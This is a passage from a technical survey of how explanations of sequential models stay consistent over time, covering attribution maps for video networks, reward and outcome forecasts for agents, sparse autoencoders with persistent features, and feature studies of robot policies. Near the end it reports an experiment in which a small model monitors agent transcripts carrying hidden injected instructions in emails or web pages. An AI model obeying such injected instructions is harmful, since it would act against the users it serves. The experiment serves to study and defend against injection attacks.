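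The scores also apply to only a single prediction. One timestep later, the window has moved, the network makes a new prediction, and the scores divide a new total. The equation does not link an observation's score in one explanation to its score in the next.

A second method in the same work does connect successive predictions. It adds up an observation's scores from every window that contains it, to show how much the observation mattered overall. For the electricity data, the sums rose when particular appliances seemed to switch on. Someone observing an agent could use these sums to find observations with lasting influence, but only after those observations had left the window. Positive and negative scores also cancel out in the sum, as they did in the averages over an episode.

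### Masks for video

Methods for video networks have gone further in forcing neighbouring explanations to agree. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, present STEP, which looks for the small part of a video that a network needs in order to recognise what is going on. It blurs everything outside a mask M and adjusts the mask to minimise

λ₁L_S(M) + λ₂L_K(M) − Φ_c(M ⊗ X)

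The last term is the probability the network gives to the right class c when it sees the masked video. L_S keeps the mask to a fixed share of the pixels, from 5 to 20 per cent. L_K, the new term, averages the mask over small ellipsoids that extend across space and time, and pushes the highest averages towards 1, which favours regions that persist from frame to frame. When Li and colleagues smoothed each frame's mask separately, some frames got far too much of the fixed share and others almost none.

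Li and colleagues justify the new term on the grounds that the informative part of a video usually lasts for a while and does not change sharply between frames. This is often true, but the network may still rely on a single frame. If a car brakes because a light flashed once, the new term favors an explanation spread over the frames before and after. Because STEP assumes smoothness, a smooth explanation is not evidence that the network relied on all of those frames.

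In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) criticise STEP as slow and prone to noise, and use movement instead of a smoothness term. Their method places a grid of rectangles on the first frame and moves each one with the optical flow, so that it covers the same object throughout the video. It groups rectangles that move alike, hides each group, and records how the network's output changes.

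This solves the problem of a pedestrian crossing the image, because the explanation follows the person rather than fixed pixels. But each group of rectangles gets one weight for the entire clip, so the map highlights the pedestrian from beginning to end even if only the moment they stepped off the kerb mattered. Because the rectangles start on the first frame, a car that enters later has none of its own.

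### One decomposition for all frames

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, obtain related maps for all frames without a smoothness term. They explain VideoMamba, a video network that processes small patches of each frame in sequence and stores what it has seen in an internal state. In simplified notation, the state after patch s is

h_s = a_s ⊙ h_(s−1) + v_s

where v_s is what the patch adds, a_s determines how much of the old state survives, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The network computes a_s from its input. Once a particular video has fixed these values, the final state is simply a sum with one term per patch:

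h_S = Σ_s q_s, where q_s = a_S ⊙ … ⊙ a_(s+1) ⊙ v_s

A patch's contribution is what it added, reduced by everything that followed. READ converts these contributions into scores for a class and arranges them as one map per frame. All the maps come from a single run of the network, so they are comparable, and sharp changes between frames remain visible. The sum of the contributions is exact within each layer, but the step from there to the final output is an approximation.

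Because READ treats a_s as fixed, the decomposition also misses any influence a patch may have by changing a_s and making the network forget what came before. A further step reduces the scores of patches on which layers disagree, which makes the maps cleaner but may hide real evidence for and against a class.

To test the maps, Trędowicz and colleagues inserted and removed whole frames in order of importance and measured how quickly the network's output changed. READ scored higher than MambaLRP, the strongest alternative, on two of three datasets (0.298 against 0.253 for instructional videos and 0.144 against 0.139 for a general collection of human actions). It scored lower on Something-Something (0.154 against 0.184), where the classes are hand movements that usually cannot be recognised from one frame. MambaLRP ranked regions within frames better on all three datasets.

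An attribution method can be consistent for the wrong reason. In 300 clips of human actions, Layer-CAM ranked the first of 16 frames highest in 86.7 per cent of cases, MambaLRP in 67 per cent and READ in 28 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent by chance. VideoMamba, the model being explained, reads each clip both forwards and backwards, and in the backward pass the first frame comes just before the classifier reads the state. Trędowicz and colleagues regard the preference for this frame as a bias caused by the reading order. A similar bias in an agent's explanations would look like a steady interest in one part of its history.

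VideoMamba gives one label to a whole clip, so READ's maps, like those of STEP and the moving rectangles, are parts of one explanation. An agent that acts at every frame would need a new decomposition for every action. If its network processed observations only in order of arrival, an old observation's contribution to the state at t + 1 would be its contribution at t multiplied by a_(t+1). Any further change in the observation's score would have to come from how the policy uses the state. This would separate forgetting from a change in how the agent decides, but READ's tests cover only video classifiers.

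### Explaining an action by a forecast

One can also explain an action by what is likely to follow and when, instead of dividing credit among inputs. Many agents already estimate the future. For each possible action, a DQN agent computes a value Q, the total reward it expects, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. A single total does not show whether the agent expects one large reward soon or many small ones later.

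Temporal Reward Decomposition splits the total by date. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. The network gives N + 1 numbers for each action instead of one. The numbers q_0 to q_(N−1) are the discounted rewards expected at each of the next N steps, and q_N covers everything after that. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, reaches state s′ and would next take action a′, training moves the numbers towards these targets:

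- q_0(s, a) towards r
- q_k(s, a) towards γ·q_(k−1)(s′, a′), for k from 1 to N − 1
- q_N(s, a) towards γ·(q_(N−1)(s′, a′) + q_N(s′, a′))

The targets add up to r + γQ(s′, a′), the ordinary target for Q, so the parts sum to the value the agent uses to choose an action. Towers and colleagues retrained existing DQN agents for Atari games this way with little effect on performance. If the only possible reward is 1, an expected reward of 0.8 before discounting means the agent predicts an 80 per cent chance of receiving it. Attributing each part separately shows which areas of the screen matter for near rewards and which for distant ones.

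Temporal Policy Decomposition extends the idea to outcomes other than reward, such as whether the car will have to stop. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, learn a forecast F_k for each number of steps k up to a chosen limit. The shortest forecast learns from the outcome itself, and each of the others learns from the next shorter one:

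F_k(s, a) ← F_k(s, a) + η·[F_(k−1)(s′, a′) − F_k(s, a)]

where η is a small step size. Because a′ is the action the policy would choose in s′, the method can learn from data that a different policy collected. It can also make forecasts for actions the agent rejected. For example, it might show that braking now leads to a 1 per cent chance of a collision three steps later and holding speed to a 20 per cent chance. In their experiments, Ruggeri and colleagues found the forecasts accurate and used them to show where the agent was heading and how the parts of its reward combined, which can help a designer adjust the reward.

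In Beechey and colleagues' terms, a forecast explains a prediction rather than behaviour. It does not identify the inputs that led to an action. Its advantage over attributions is that probability theory determines how it should change over time.

### How a forecast should change

Let Y be an outcome at a fixed later date, and let M_t be its expected value given the history h_t, assuming that the agent continues to follow its policy. One step later the history is longer and the forecast is M_(t+1). The law of iterated expectations states that averaging over what one might learn gives back what one expected before learning it:

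E[M_(t+1) | h_t] = E[E[Y | h_(t+1)] | h_t] = E[Y | h_t] = M_t

Today's forecast must equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts for the same date. The forecast may change a great deal, but nobody who knows the history should be able to predict the direction of the change. If the predicted probability of a collision always rises as a car approaches a junction, the initial forecast was too low.

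Suppose a car is two steps from a pedestrian crossing and the forecast chance that it will have to stop there is 0.3. At the next step it will see whether anyone is waiting. If someone is, which has a probability of 0.25, the forecast rises to 0.9. Otherwise it falls to 0.1. The average is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, as required. A correct explanation should therefore jump from 0.3 to 0.9 when the car sees someone waiting.

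Discounting has to be removed before comparing forecasts made at different steps. Suppose stopping loses 10 points and γ is 0.9. If the expected loss is 3 points, its discounted value two steps ahead is 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. One step later, the discounted value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 if someone is waiting and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if not, and the average is 2.7. The discounted forecast grows by a ninth on average only because the possible stop is one step closer. For the numbers in Temporal Reward Decomposition, the condition is therefore that q_k at step t equals the average of γ·q_(k−1) at step t + 1.

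Compared forecasts must also refer to the same moment. A forecast for "five steps ahead" refers to a different moment at each timestep, so it can change even when the agent's prospects have not. The matching forecast at the next timestep is the one for four steps ahead.

The condition also determines how much a forecast should move. If M is the current forecast probability of an event, the squared changes in the forecast until the outcome is known should add up to M(1 − M) on average. At the crossing this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The first step contributes 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12, and the remaining uncertainty contributes 0.09. Over many episodes, forecasts that flicker will exceed this amount, and forecasts that react too little at first will tend to correct themselves later in a predictable direction.

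Smoothing therefore breaks the condition. If the display shows the average of the last two forecasts, it will show 0.6 when someone is waiting at the crossing, and anyone who knows the method can predict that it will rise to about 0.9 at the next step. Unlike most of the explanations discussed so far, these forecasts have an agreed amount of change against which to judge a smooth series.

One episode is not enough to test the condition, because it contains only one of the possible next steps. An experimenter has to collect many episodes, group the timesteps by something known at the time, such as whether a pedestrian was visible, and check that the average change in each group is close to zero. Without the grouping, a forecast that stayed at 0.3 until the car reached the crossing would pass on average over all episodes, even though it would fail among those where a pedestrian had been visible.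 The test must also include the last step, from the final forecast to the actual outcome, because otherwise a constant forecast would always pass.

Forecasts may fail the condition because the forecasting network needs more training, the recorded actions come from a different policy, or the network lacks memory. A network that sees only the current observation can lose information between steps, so its forecasts may not satisfy the condition even with perfect training.

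Passing the test shows that the forecasts match what happens when the agent acts, but not why the agent acts. Two cars that behave identically have the same correct forecasts, even if one brakes for pedestrians and the other for the shadows that always accompany them. Someone could produce these forecasts from recordings alone, without examining either car's network.

An agent may also act on wrong expectations. Suppose a robot searches the same empty cupboard in every episode because its value estimates include a reward there. A faithful explanation would show a high expected reward that drops each time the robot opens the door. These explanations would fail the test in every episode, and the predictable drop would reveal the mistaken expectation.

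## Sparse features that persist across steps

Many features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) flicker from step to step, which makes it hard to follow an episode by watching features such as "the car ahead is braking" switch on and off. Researchers have studied this mainly in video and text, and several groups have built autoencoders whose features stay active longer. Only one of the experiments below uses recordings of acting agents.

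### How a small change swaps one feature for another

An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes each token of a text, or each patch of a video frame, separately. Its training loss sums the reconstruction errors of individual activations, so the order of the tokens doesn't affect the loss. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that this amounts to assuming that each token's features are statistically independent of the next token's.

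The top-k rule then turns small changes into large ones. Suppose a dictionary has two features with perpendicular directions, and only the stronger one may stay active (k = 1):

| Step | Activation | Code with k = 1 | Code with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.51, 0) | (0.51, 0.49) |
| t + 1 | (0.49, 0.51) | (0, 0.51) | (0.49, 0.51) |

The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but with k = 1 their codes have a similarity of 0. The code moves about 25 times as far as the activation. This ratio grows without limit as the two strengths get closer, as it did for the car that brakes at ten metres. Training doesn't discourage the swap, because both codes reconstruct their activations equally well.

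In a real dictionary with a larger k, the problem affects the kth strongest feature and the one just below it. These are usually weak, so the code as a whole changes less, but an observer following one of them still sees it vanish. Many text studies use the BatchTopK variant, which limits the number of active features per batch rather than per input during training. Afterwards it keeps every feature above a fixed threshold, so whether a feature is kept no longer depends on the strength of the others. But if the threshold is 0.5, a feature whose strength falls from 0.51 to 0.49 still disappears.

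Lubana and colleagues prove that some switching is unavoidable if the activations around a point vary in at least k directions and the reconstruction error is low. Any fixed set of k features can reproduce only a flat, k-dimensional slice of the activation space. Activations that spread or curve out of that slice need a different set, so some neighbouring points must get different features. They also found that language-model activations vary in more directions as a text goes on, while k stays the same, which suggests that flicker should get worse in long texts.

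### Flicker in video

Dokme and Vishwanath measured the fall in average lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.435 to 0.277 on video, using DINOv2, a network trained on still images. They applied it to 16 frames per clip, each divided into 256 patches, and trained a dictionary of 6,144 features with k = 64. The clips show hands handling objects, such as pushing something from left to right. After encoding, 95 per cent of the features had an autocorrelation below 0.3. They say a feature for a hand pushing an object may be active in frame 3, absent in frame 4 and active again in frame 6.

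They attribute the loss to the top-k rule, which is probably the main cause. But a feature can also switch off correctly. The measurement follows a fixed patch, so a "hand" feature should switch off when the hand leaves that patch. A specific feature will react more sharply to this movement than the original activation, which mixes many properties of the patch.

Their remedy is a contrastive loss, an extra term that rewards similar codes for the same patch in consecutive frames:

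L = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(sim(z_t,i, z_(t+1),i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(z_t,i, z_(t+1),j)/τ) ]

Here z_t,i is the code of patch i in frame t, sim is the cosine similarity, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar codes from dissimilar ones. The numerator compares a patch with itself one frame later, and the denominator compares it with all N patches in the batch. Without the denominator, the autoencoder could minimize the loss by giving every patch the same code.

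Dokme and Vishwanath also tried two ways of smoothing the standard features after training. One was a running average that gives the newest frame a weight of α. The other pooled the active features of two neighbouring frames and chose the top k again. To see how much information remained, they trained a simple classifier on each set of features to recognise which of 174 kinds of action was taking place.

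| Representation | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance explained (R²) | Actions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.435 | – | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.277 | 0.454 | 19.1% |
| Contrastive | 0.299 | 0.320 | 20.2% |
| Contrastive, grouped | 0.360 | 0.334 | 20.4% |
| Contrastive, grouped, tuned for coherence | 0.462 | 0.281 | 20.0% |
| Running average, α = 0.3 | 0.280 | – | 7.1% |
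| Running average, α = 0.5 | 0.210 | – | 7.8% |
| Top k of two frames | 0.150 | – | 8.2% |

The contrastive loss alone recovered about a seventh of the lost autocorrelation. Results improved when a fifth of the dictionary also had to reconstruct the activation by itself (the "grouped" rows). With stronger settings, the features became steadier than the activations they describe, but the share of variance explained fell from 0.454 to 0.281. In a middle layer, contrastive training also cut the classifier's accuracy from 11.3 to 2.4 per cent.

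Dokme and Vishwanath say that smoothing after training improves coherence by construction, but only one of their three smoothed versions beat the standard autoencoder, by 0.003, and the other two did worse. A running average normally raises autocorrelation, so these results are odd and are weak evidence against smoothing in general. A softer selection rule did not solve the problem either. With the softest setting they tried, R² was −0.32, worse than always predicting the average activation.

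Features that flicker can still be informative. When Dokme and Vishwanath set the 50 features with the largest weights in their classifier to zero, accuracy with the standard autoencoder fell from 19.1 to 16.3 per cent. Removing 50 random features left it at 19.2 per cent. With the contrastive autoencoder, removing only ten features lowered accuracy by 9.3 points. They cite this larger drop as evidence that unstable features matter, but it shows that contrastive training had concentrated the information in a few features. Both tests used the researchers' own classifier, so they do not show whether DINOv2 relies on these features.

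### High-level and low-level features

The contrastive loss comes from the Temporal SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues developed for text. They start from a simple model of a speaker. Some of what shapes each word, such as the topic and the speaker's intent, stays the same throughout a passage, while grammar and word choice change from one token to the next. Their autoencoder accordingly reserves 20 per cent of its features for high-level content and trains on

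L = ‖x_t − x̂_high‖² + ‖x_t − x̂_all‖² + α·L_contrast

where x̂_high is the reconstruction from the high-level features alone and x̂_all the one from all features. The contrastive term applies only to the high-level group and compares neighbouring tokens. The low-level features are free to change as quickly as they like and pick up whatever the others leave over.

Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features on two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. On their smoothness score, where lower is smoother, Gemma's high-level features scored 0.10 and its low-level features 0.15. But the dictionary as a whole scored 0.13, the same as an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. The method seems to have separated steadier features from less steady ones without making them steadier overall. This is still useful because an observer can display only the steadier group, and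 the dictionary reconstructed almost as much of the variance (75 per cent, compared with 76).

The sorting may depend on details of the training. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and got the same scores for Gemma as Bhalla and colleagues. For Pythia, however, their high-level features were rougher than their low-level ones (0.18 and 0.11), whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported the reverse (0.09 and 0.17).

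The high-level features carry more information about context. Probes restricted to a few features identified the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, better than they did with ordinary autoencoders, and they identified parts of speech about as well. The contrast with other passages mattered. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced it with a plain penalty on the difference between neighbouring codes, the features were rougher and carried less information about subject and context. When they compared each token with a random one up to about 25 tokens back, accuracy on context rose by 0.11 and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. So the time span the designer chooses influences which features the autoencoder finds.

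High-level features also worked better for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. Across 30 features, steering with high-level features changed the content of the text with less damage to its coherence than steering with ordinary features, which often made the model repeat a word at high strengths. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is because steering keeps a feature active for a whole passage, as high-level features normally are.

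Once trained, a Temporal SAE computes a token's features from that token's activation alone. Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. Most of the leading features switched at the boundaries, but a few stayed active in later, unrelated parts. Since the autoencoder carries nothing over from earlier tokens, the language model's own activations must have contained a trace of the earlier text.

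### What the context predicts

Lubana and colleagues leave it to the context to determine what is slow. Their Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a predictable and a novel part:

x_t ≈ D z_p,t + D z_n,t

An attention layer computes z_p,t as a weighted mixture of codes from earlier tokens. A standard top-k encoder then describes the remainder, x_t − D z_p,t. The current activation helps choose the mixture weights, so calling D z_p,t "predictable" means that the context can account for it, not that it could have been forecast a token earlier. The motivation is that up to 80 per cent of an activation's variance lies in directions that the previous 500 tokens already span.

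On Gemma 2 2B, the method and a BatchTopK autoencoder each explained 79 per cent of the variance in web text. With half as many training tokens, Luo and colleagues found that the method explained 62 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the autoencoder.

The predictable codes follow the structure of a text well. In 50 short stories with clear event boundaries, these codes were similar for tokens from the same event and dissimilar for tokens from different events. Ordinary SAE codes had little in common even for tokens from the same event. In chat conversations, the predictable codes separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and traced a smooth path through the conversation, while the ordinary codes zigzagged.

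Lubana and colleagues also tested misleading sentences, but the result is harder to interpret. In "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb, but readers at first take it for a noun. The test compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous ones like "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between subject and verb was nearly the same in both kinds of sentence for the predictable codes, but differed a great deal for ordinary codes. They take this as a sign that the predictable part keeps the correct reading available. But any code that hardly changes between neighbouring words would produce a similar result.

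Lubana and colleagues also ran a causal test. They gave the model a long list of words generated by a random walk on a small network, in which each word could be followed only by its neighbours. They then edited the activation at the last word to match a different word in the network. When they made this edit using the predictable codes, the model's next-word predictions changed as the network implied for four of nine target words. None of the other codes had this effect.

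Smoothness is built into the predictable part. The mixtures at neighbouring tokens share all but one component, so the predictable part can change sharply only if the attention weights do. It is also far from sparse. In the version Luo and colleagues trained on Gemma, an average of 3,678 out of 16,384 entries were active per token, too many for anyone to read, and the attention layer added about a billion parameters.

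The two parts compete during training, and in the Llama models the novel part often dominated until Lubana and colleagues changed its selection rule. It also dominated in a layer about four fifths of the way through Llama. The researchers suspect that late layers discard context to predict the next token. If so, the same network could have steady features in its middle layers and quickly changing ones near its output.

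### A timescale for each feature

In Persistent SAEs, the method of Luo and colleagues, each feature learns how long it should last. The encoder first computes a sparse strength a_t,j for feature j at token t, as usual. A running average then carries it forward:

h_t,j = λ_j h_(t−1),j + (1 − λ_j) a_t,j

The decoder reconstructs the activation from h instead of a. Training adjusts each λ_j, up to 0.999, only to improve reconstruction, so a feature becomes slow if its past values help reconstruct later activations.

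Most features were fast. In Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13, so the median feature keeps about 13 per cent of its state from one token to the next. The median rose with model size, to 0.34 in the 12-billion-parameter version. Luo and colleagues call the 1 per cent of features with the highest λ slow. One of Gemma's slow features responds to cosmology and has a λ of 0.92, so its state halves in about eight tokens. Such a feature can stay active for a whole article only because new words keep reactivating it.

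On Gemma, the reconstructions explained 73 per cent of the variance, the same as with BatchTopK. The slow features contained much of the information about the subject of a text. In a test on joined exam questions, a probe using only the slowest 1 per cent of features scored 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1 per cent (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the slow features were harder to describe in words than the fast ones, which typically respond to a particular string such as "all of".

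A running average can look smooth even if the feature underneath flickers. Suppose a strength alternates between 1 and 0 at every token. With λ = 0.9, its state soon alternates between 0.53 and 0.47. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their slow features are smooth partly by construction, and they published the smoothness scores from before and after averaging:

| Features | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
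|---|---|---|
| Slow, running average | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Slow, before averaging | 0.206 | 0.263 |
| Fast, running average | 0.195 | 0.175 |
| Fast, before averaging | 0.215 | 0.202 |

Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.14 or 0.15 on the same models. So the slow features are rougher than ordinary ones before averaging, and all of their apparent steadiness comes from the averaging.

Luo and colleagues reply that the averaging is useful because it combines weak evidence from many tokens into a clear signal. In a text made of sentences on four subjects, the states of the slow features were more similar within a subject than between subjects by 0.57, compared with 0.03 for the same features before averaging. This is a good argument for using the state to track a subject. But the autoencoder computes the average, and the language model may or may not do anything equivalent.

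They also tried simply averaging the features of an already trained autoencoder across steps. With a λ of 0.9 for every feature, the variance explained on Gemma fell from 73 to 25 per cent, or to 33 per cent with a retrained decoder. When they instead learned a separate λ for each feature after training, explained variance stayed at 73 per cent, but the slowest features contained little information about the subject. Simple averaging was still the best method for identifying the subject. A probe on all the averaged features scored 0.91, compared with 0.79 before averaging and 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. In the video study, smoothing had more than halved the classifier's accuracy, so its effect depends on the data and on what one wants to predict from the features.

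### One description for a whole passage

Instead of following features from token to token, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages a language model's activations over an entire conversation turn and trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the averages. Averaging mostly removes details specific to single words but preserves the topic, the style and the model's persona. The method does not assume that neighbouring tokens resemble each other, and Der and colleagues observe that features for concepts often activate at scattered positions in a text instead of varying smoothly.

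The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a large public collection of chats. In one turn, the assistant wrongly states that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder, summed over the turn, were about digits and numerical reasoning and did not indicate that the answer was wrong.

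Der and colleagues then asked a language model to judge which of two feature lists described a turn more completely. It chose the turn-averaged list in 87.9 per cent of comparisons, but this preference fell to chance when the experimenters supplied the beginning of its reply. The judge did worse with turn-averaged features when it had to pick the right turn from ten candidates, succeeding 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent using the peak activations of ordinary features, which preserve distinctive details.

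A turn-averaged autoencoder cannot describe single tokens. Its squared reconstruction error on them was 1.8 times the squared size of the activations, so an output of zero would have been more accurate. Der and colleagues also trained a combined version that reconstructs the averages with half of its dictionary and the tokens with all of it. This version was nearly as accurate as the specialised autoencoders on both, but its lists won only 31.5 per cent of the comparisons.

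Averaging over a turn removes flicker within the turn because it no longer represents each step separately. If a model begins a reply by refusing a request and ends by granting it, the turn gets a single code that mixes the refusal with the agreement.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the benefit comes from the longer span or from what the autoencoder is trained to predict. They cut documents into passages of 32 to 512 tokens and averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over each passage. Their Mean-Chunk autoencoder reconstructs the average it receives. Cross-Chunk instead predicts the average of the neighbouring passage, and Joint-Chunk does both. The language model processes the neighbouring passage separately so that no information can leak between the two.

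Mean-Chunk was better at finding features with a general meaning. In random samples of 1,000 features, 34.8 per cent of Mean-Chunk's features responded to a stable concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder. Wang and colleagues also looked for features that detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another. An ordinary backtracking feature tends to respond to the word "wait", even in "Please wait by the entrance". After they removed such cue words from the passages, Mean-Chunk still recognised 66 per cent of the cases, while neither token-level method reached 5 per cent. On the original passages, which included the cue words, Temporal SAEs detected reasoning best.

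Cross-Chunk had the most persistent features. Wang and colleagues measured how often a feature was active in both of two adjacent passages and subtracted how often this happened for passages from different documents. Without the subtraction, a feature that is always active would look perfectly persistent. Cross-Chunk was also best at finding a passage's neighbour when the two had few words in common. The neighbour was among its top five candidates in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 64.1 per cent for Temporal SAEs. Both tests resemble Cross-Chunk's training task, so they probably favour it. That training also doesn't reward representing anything that happens in only one passage, which for an agent could include the single event that changed what it did next.

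### Does meaning change slowly?

These methods all assume that the important content of a text lasts longer than a token. The best evidence for this comes from autoencoders built without this assumption. For ordinary dictionaries, Luo and colleagues computed R(τ), the share of the rise along a feature's direction that remains τ tokens later. According to their fitted curves, about 23 per cent of the rise present after one token remains after 100 tokens. In text made of sentences from different documents, less than 2 per cent remains. Since neither the dictionary nor the measure favours persistence, the difference must come from the language model's response to a continuing document.

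The effect is widespread but small. Past features reduced the error in reconstructing the next activation by 0.9 per cent at most. Between 9 and 24 per cent of features, depending on the model and autoencoder, did not reduce this error.

Most tests of the new methods use labels that stay constant over a passage, such as its subject, the speaker or the current event in a story. Averaging makes anything constant easier to detect, so success on these tests does not show that meaning in general changes slowly. If a user tells an agent to delete a folder and then adds "no, keep it", a feature for deleting files could stay active through both sentences, while the word that reverses the instruction is only one token long.

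Some of the researchers' own results suggest that fast features carry meaning too. Lubana and colleagues found features for optimism and manipulation in the novel part of the activation. Luo and colleagues found that fast features are especially active at nouns, and slow ones at punctuation and conjunctions. They interpret this as a division of labour in which slow features collect context at the points where a sentence is organised.

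A steady feature is also weaker evidence about the model than it appears. In a contrastive autoencoder, the encoder has no memory, so a steady feature does reflect something steady in the activations. But the autoencoder was trained to find steady directions, and the rest of the activation may be changing quickly. In a Persistent SAE, the state can be steady while the underlying feature flickers, so an observer should plot both. The state also lags when an agent abruptly changes its plan. With a λ of 0.92, a feature will still be at about half strength eight tokens later.

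In one experiment, Luo and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B act as a monitor, reading transcripts of agents based on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The agents carried out banking, travel and office tasks, and in some runs an email or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction. The researchers kept only the attacks that failed, so that harmful actions would not reveal the attack. They trained probes at the end of the untrusted text and applied them up to 350 tokens later.

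Immediately after the untrusted text, fast features and ordinary autoencoders detected the instruction best. Further from the text, their accuracy fell towards chance, and the slow features retained more of the signal. Luo and colleagues suggest that the running average and renewed activity of the same features both contribute. For a feature with a λ of 0.92, less than 2 per cent of the original state remains after 50 tokens, so at longer distances renewed activity must account for nearly all of the remaining signal. In that case, the monitor's own activations still contain a trace of the instruction.

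To test whether the monitor uses this information, the researchers asked it whether the transcript contained an injected instruction and pushed its activation along directions built from the probes. Directions from slow features shifted its answer the most, and did so in the expected way at every distance. Directions from ordinary autoencoders shifted it only slightly or the opposite way. The intervention acted only on the monitor, so it does not show what the original agents used when they ignored the instruction.

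## Internal features over robot runs and long conversations

Researchers have also tracked sparse features through robot policy runs, where they can compare when a feature is active with what the robot was doing. In long conversations, they have tracked probes and found that the meaning of a probe's reading can reverse partway through.

### Features that change at events

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", into movements of a robot arm. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, outputs each action as seven tokens. The newer π0.5 has a vision-language network (the backbone) and a separate network (the action expert) that plans many movements at a time. Most of the tests below use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks that take roughly a hundred to several hundred timesteps.

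Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for features that change at events during a robot's task. They located the events without using the network's activations. An algorithm picked the fewest points on the gripper's path that could be joined by straight lines while staying close to the path, which gave about four to seven points per episode. They then grouped points with similar images, arm positions and progress through the task, and kept groups that appeared in at least half of a task's episodes. The groups include grasping, carrying and releasing an object.

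Each feature gets a score for how well its strength z matches a template q in the 11 timesteps around an event at step t:

score = max(0, Σ_(δ=−5…5) q(δ)·z_(t+δ))

The three templates are a pulse that peaks at the event, a switch from off to on, and a switch from on to off. Each template's values sum to zero and their squares sum to 1. A feature of constant strength therefore scores zero, however strong it is. A feature with a strength of 1 at the event and zero elsewhere scores 0.51, and one that switches on at the event and stays at 1 scores 1.65. The steadiest features rank last, although most stability measures favour them.

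To test whether the high-scoring features matter, Jin and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero for a whole episode. They subtracted only that feature's contribution from the activation, so the edit has no effect while the feature is inactive. The results for OpenVLA's last layer are averages over five features per row:

| Features set to zero | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 68.0% |
| Those that change most at events | 48.8% |
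| Those strongest near events | 63.8% |
| Those strongest over the whole task | 63.5% |
| Random active features | 68.7% |

In OpenVLA, a feature's change at an event was a much better sign of its importance than its strength was. The two rankings by strength selected nearly the same features and included almost none of the features that changed at events.

The result did not hold for π0.5. In the backbone, removing a single feature had little effect. In the action expert, removing a top feature from any of the three rankings made nearly every run fail, so the ranking by events had no advantage. The effect in OpenVLA also required a drastic edit. In a separate test that reduced a feature to 60 per cent of its strength, the success rate stayed the same.

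The features were also not specific to one task. Removing a feature chosen for an event in one task lowered OpenVLA's success by 17.8 points on that task and by 17.3 points on a different one. Jin and colleagues suggest that these features serve movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping. The method also identifies events only from the gripper's path, so it would miss an object that slips while the arm moves on as planned.

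### Why a brief feature can be the right explanation

A robot opens its gripper once, and the rest of the run depends on whether it did so in the right place. If a feature produces the decision to open it, that feature only has to be active for a few timesteps. A feature active for one timestep in 100 has a lag-1 autocorrelation of about −0.01, roughly that of random noise. A running average with a λ of 0.92, as for the cosmology feature in the previous section, would reduce its activation to 8 per cent of its strength.

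Jin and colleagues removed a feature for only part of an episode to test how much a short period can matter. They tested π0.5's action expert on 12 tasks, using 15 starting positions per task from which the unedited policy succeeded.

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chosen feature removed throughout | 16.7% |
| Removed for 30 steps earlier in the episode, when it was most active | 58.3% |
| Removed for the last 30 steps before completion | 71.1% |
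| Removed for the last 10 steps before completion | 83.9% |
| Random feature removed for the last 30 steps | 91.7% |

Removing a feature for thirty steps was enough to make many episodes fail, depending on when it was removed. On two of the tasks, the policy succeeded every time even without the feature. The experiment shows that a feature can matter for a short period, but it doesn't show that briefly active features matter more, because the chosen features were not necessarily brief.

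There is also evidence that forcing features to persist can remove information a robot needs. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained sparse autoencoders on five VLAs with an added contrastive loss between adjacent steps. The similarity between neighbouring codes rose from 0.86 to 0.997, and the reconstructions still explained at least 97 per cent of the variance in three of the models. But when they ran the policies on these reconstructions instead of the original activations, success fell in every model they tested. The policies apparently needed the lost differences between steps, even though these accounted for little of the variance.

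Averaging activations can cause similar problems. The robot policy π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time, with one activation for each. When Grant and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the average of the 50 activations, the policy's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent, even though the reconstruction explained over 95 per cent of the variance. They say the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from handling it or finishing the task.

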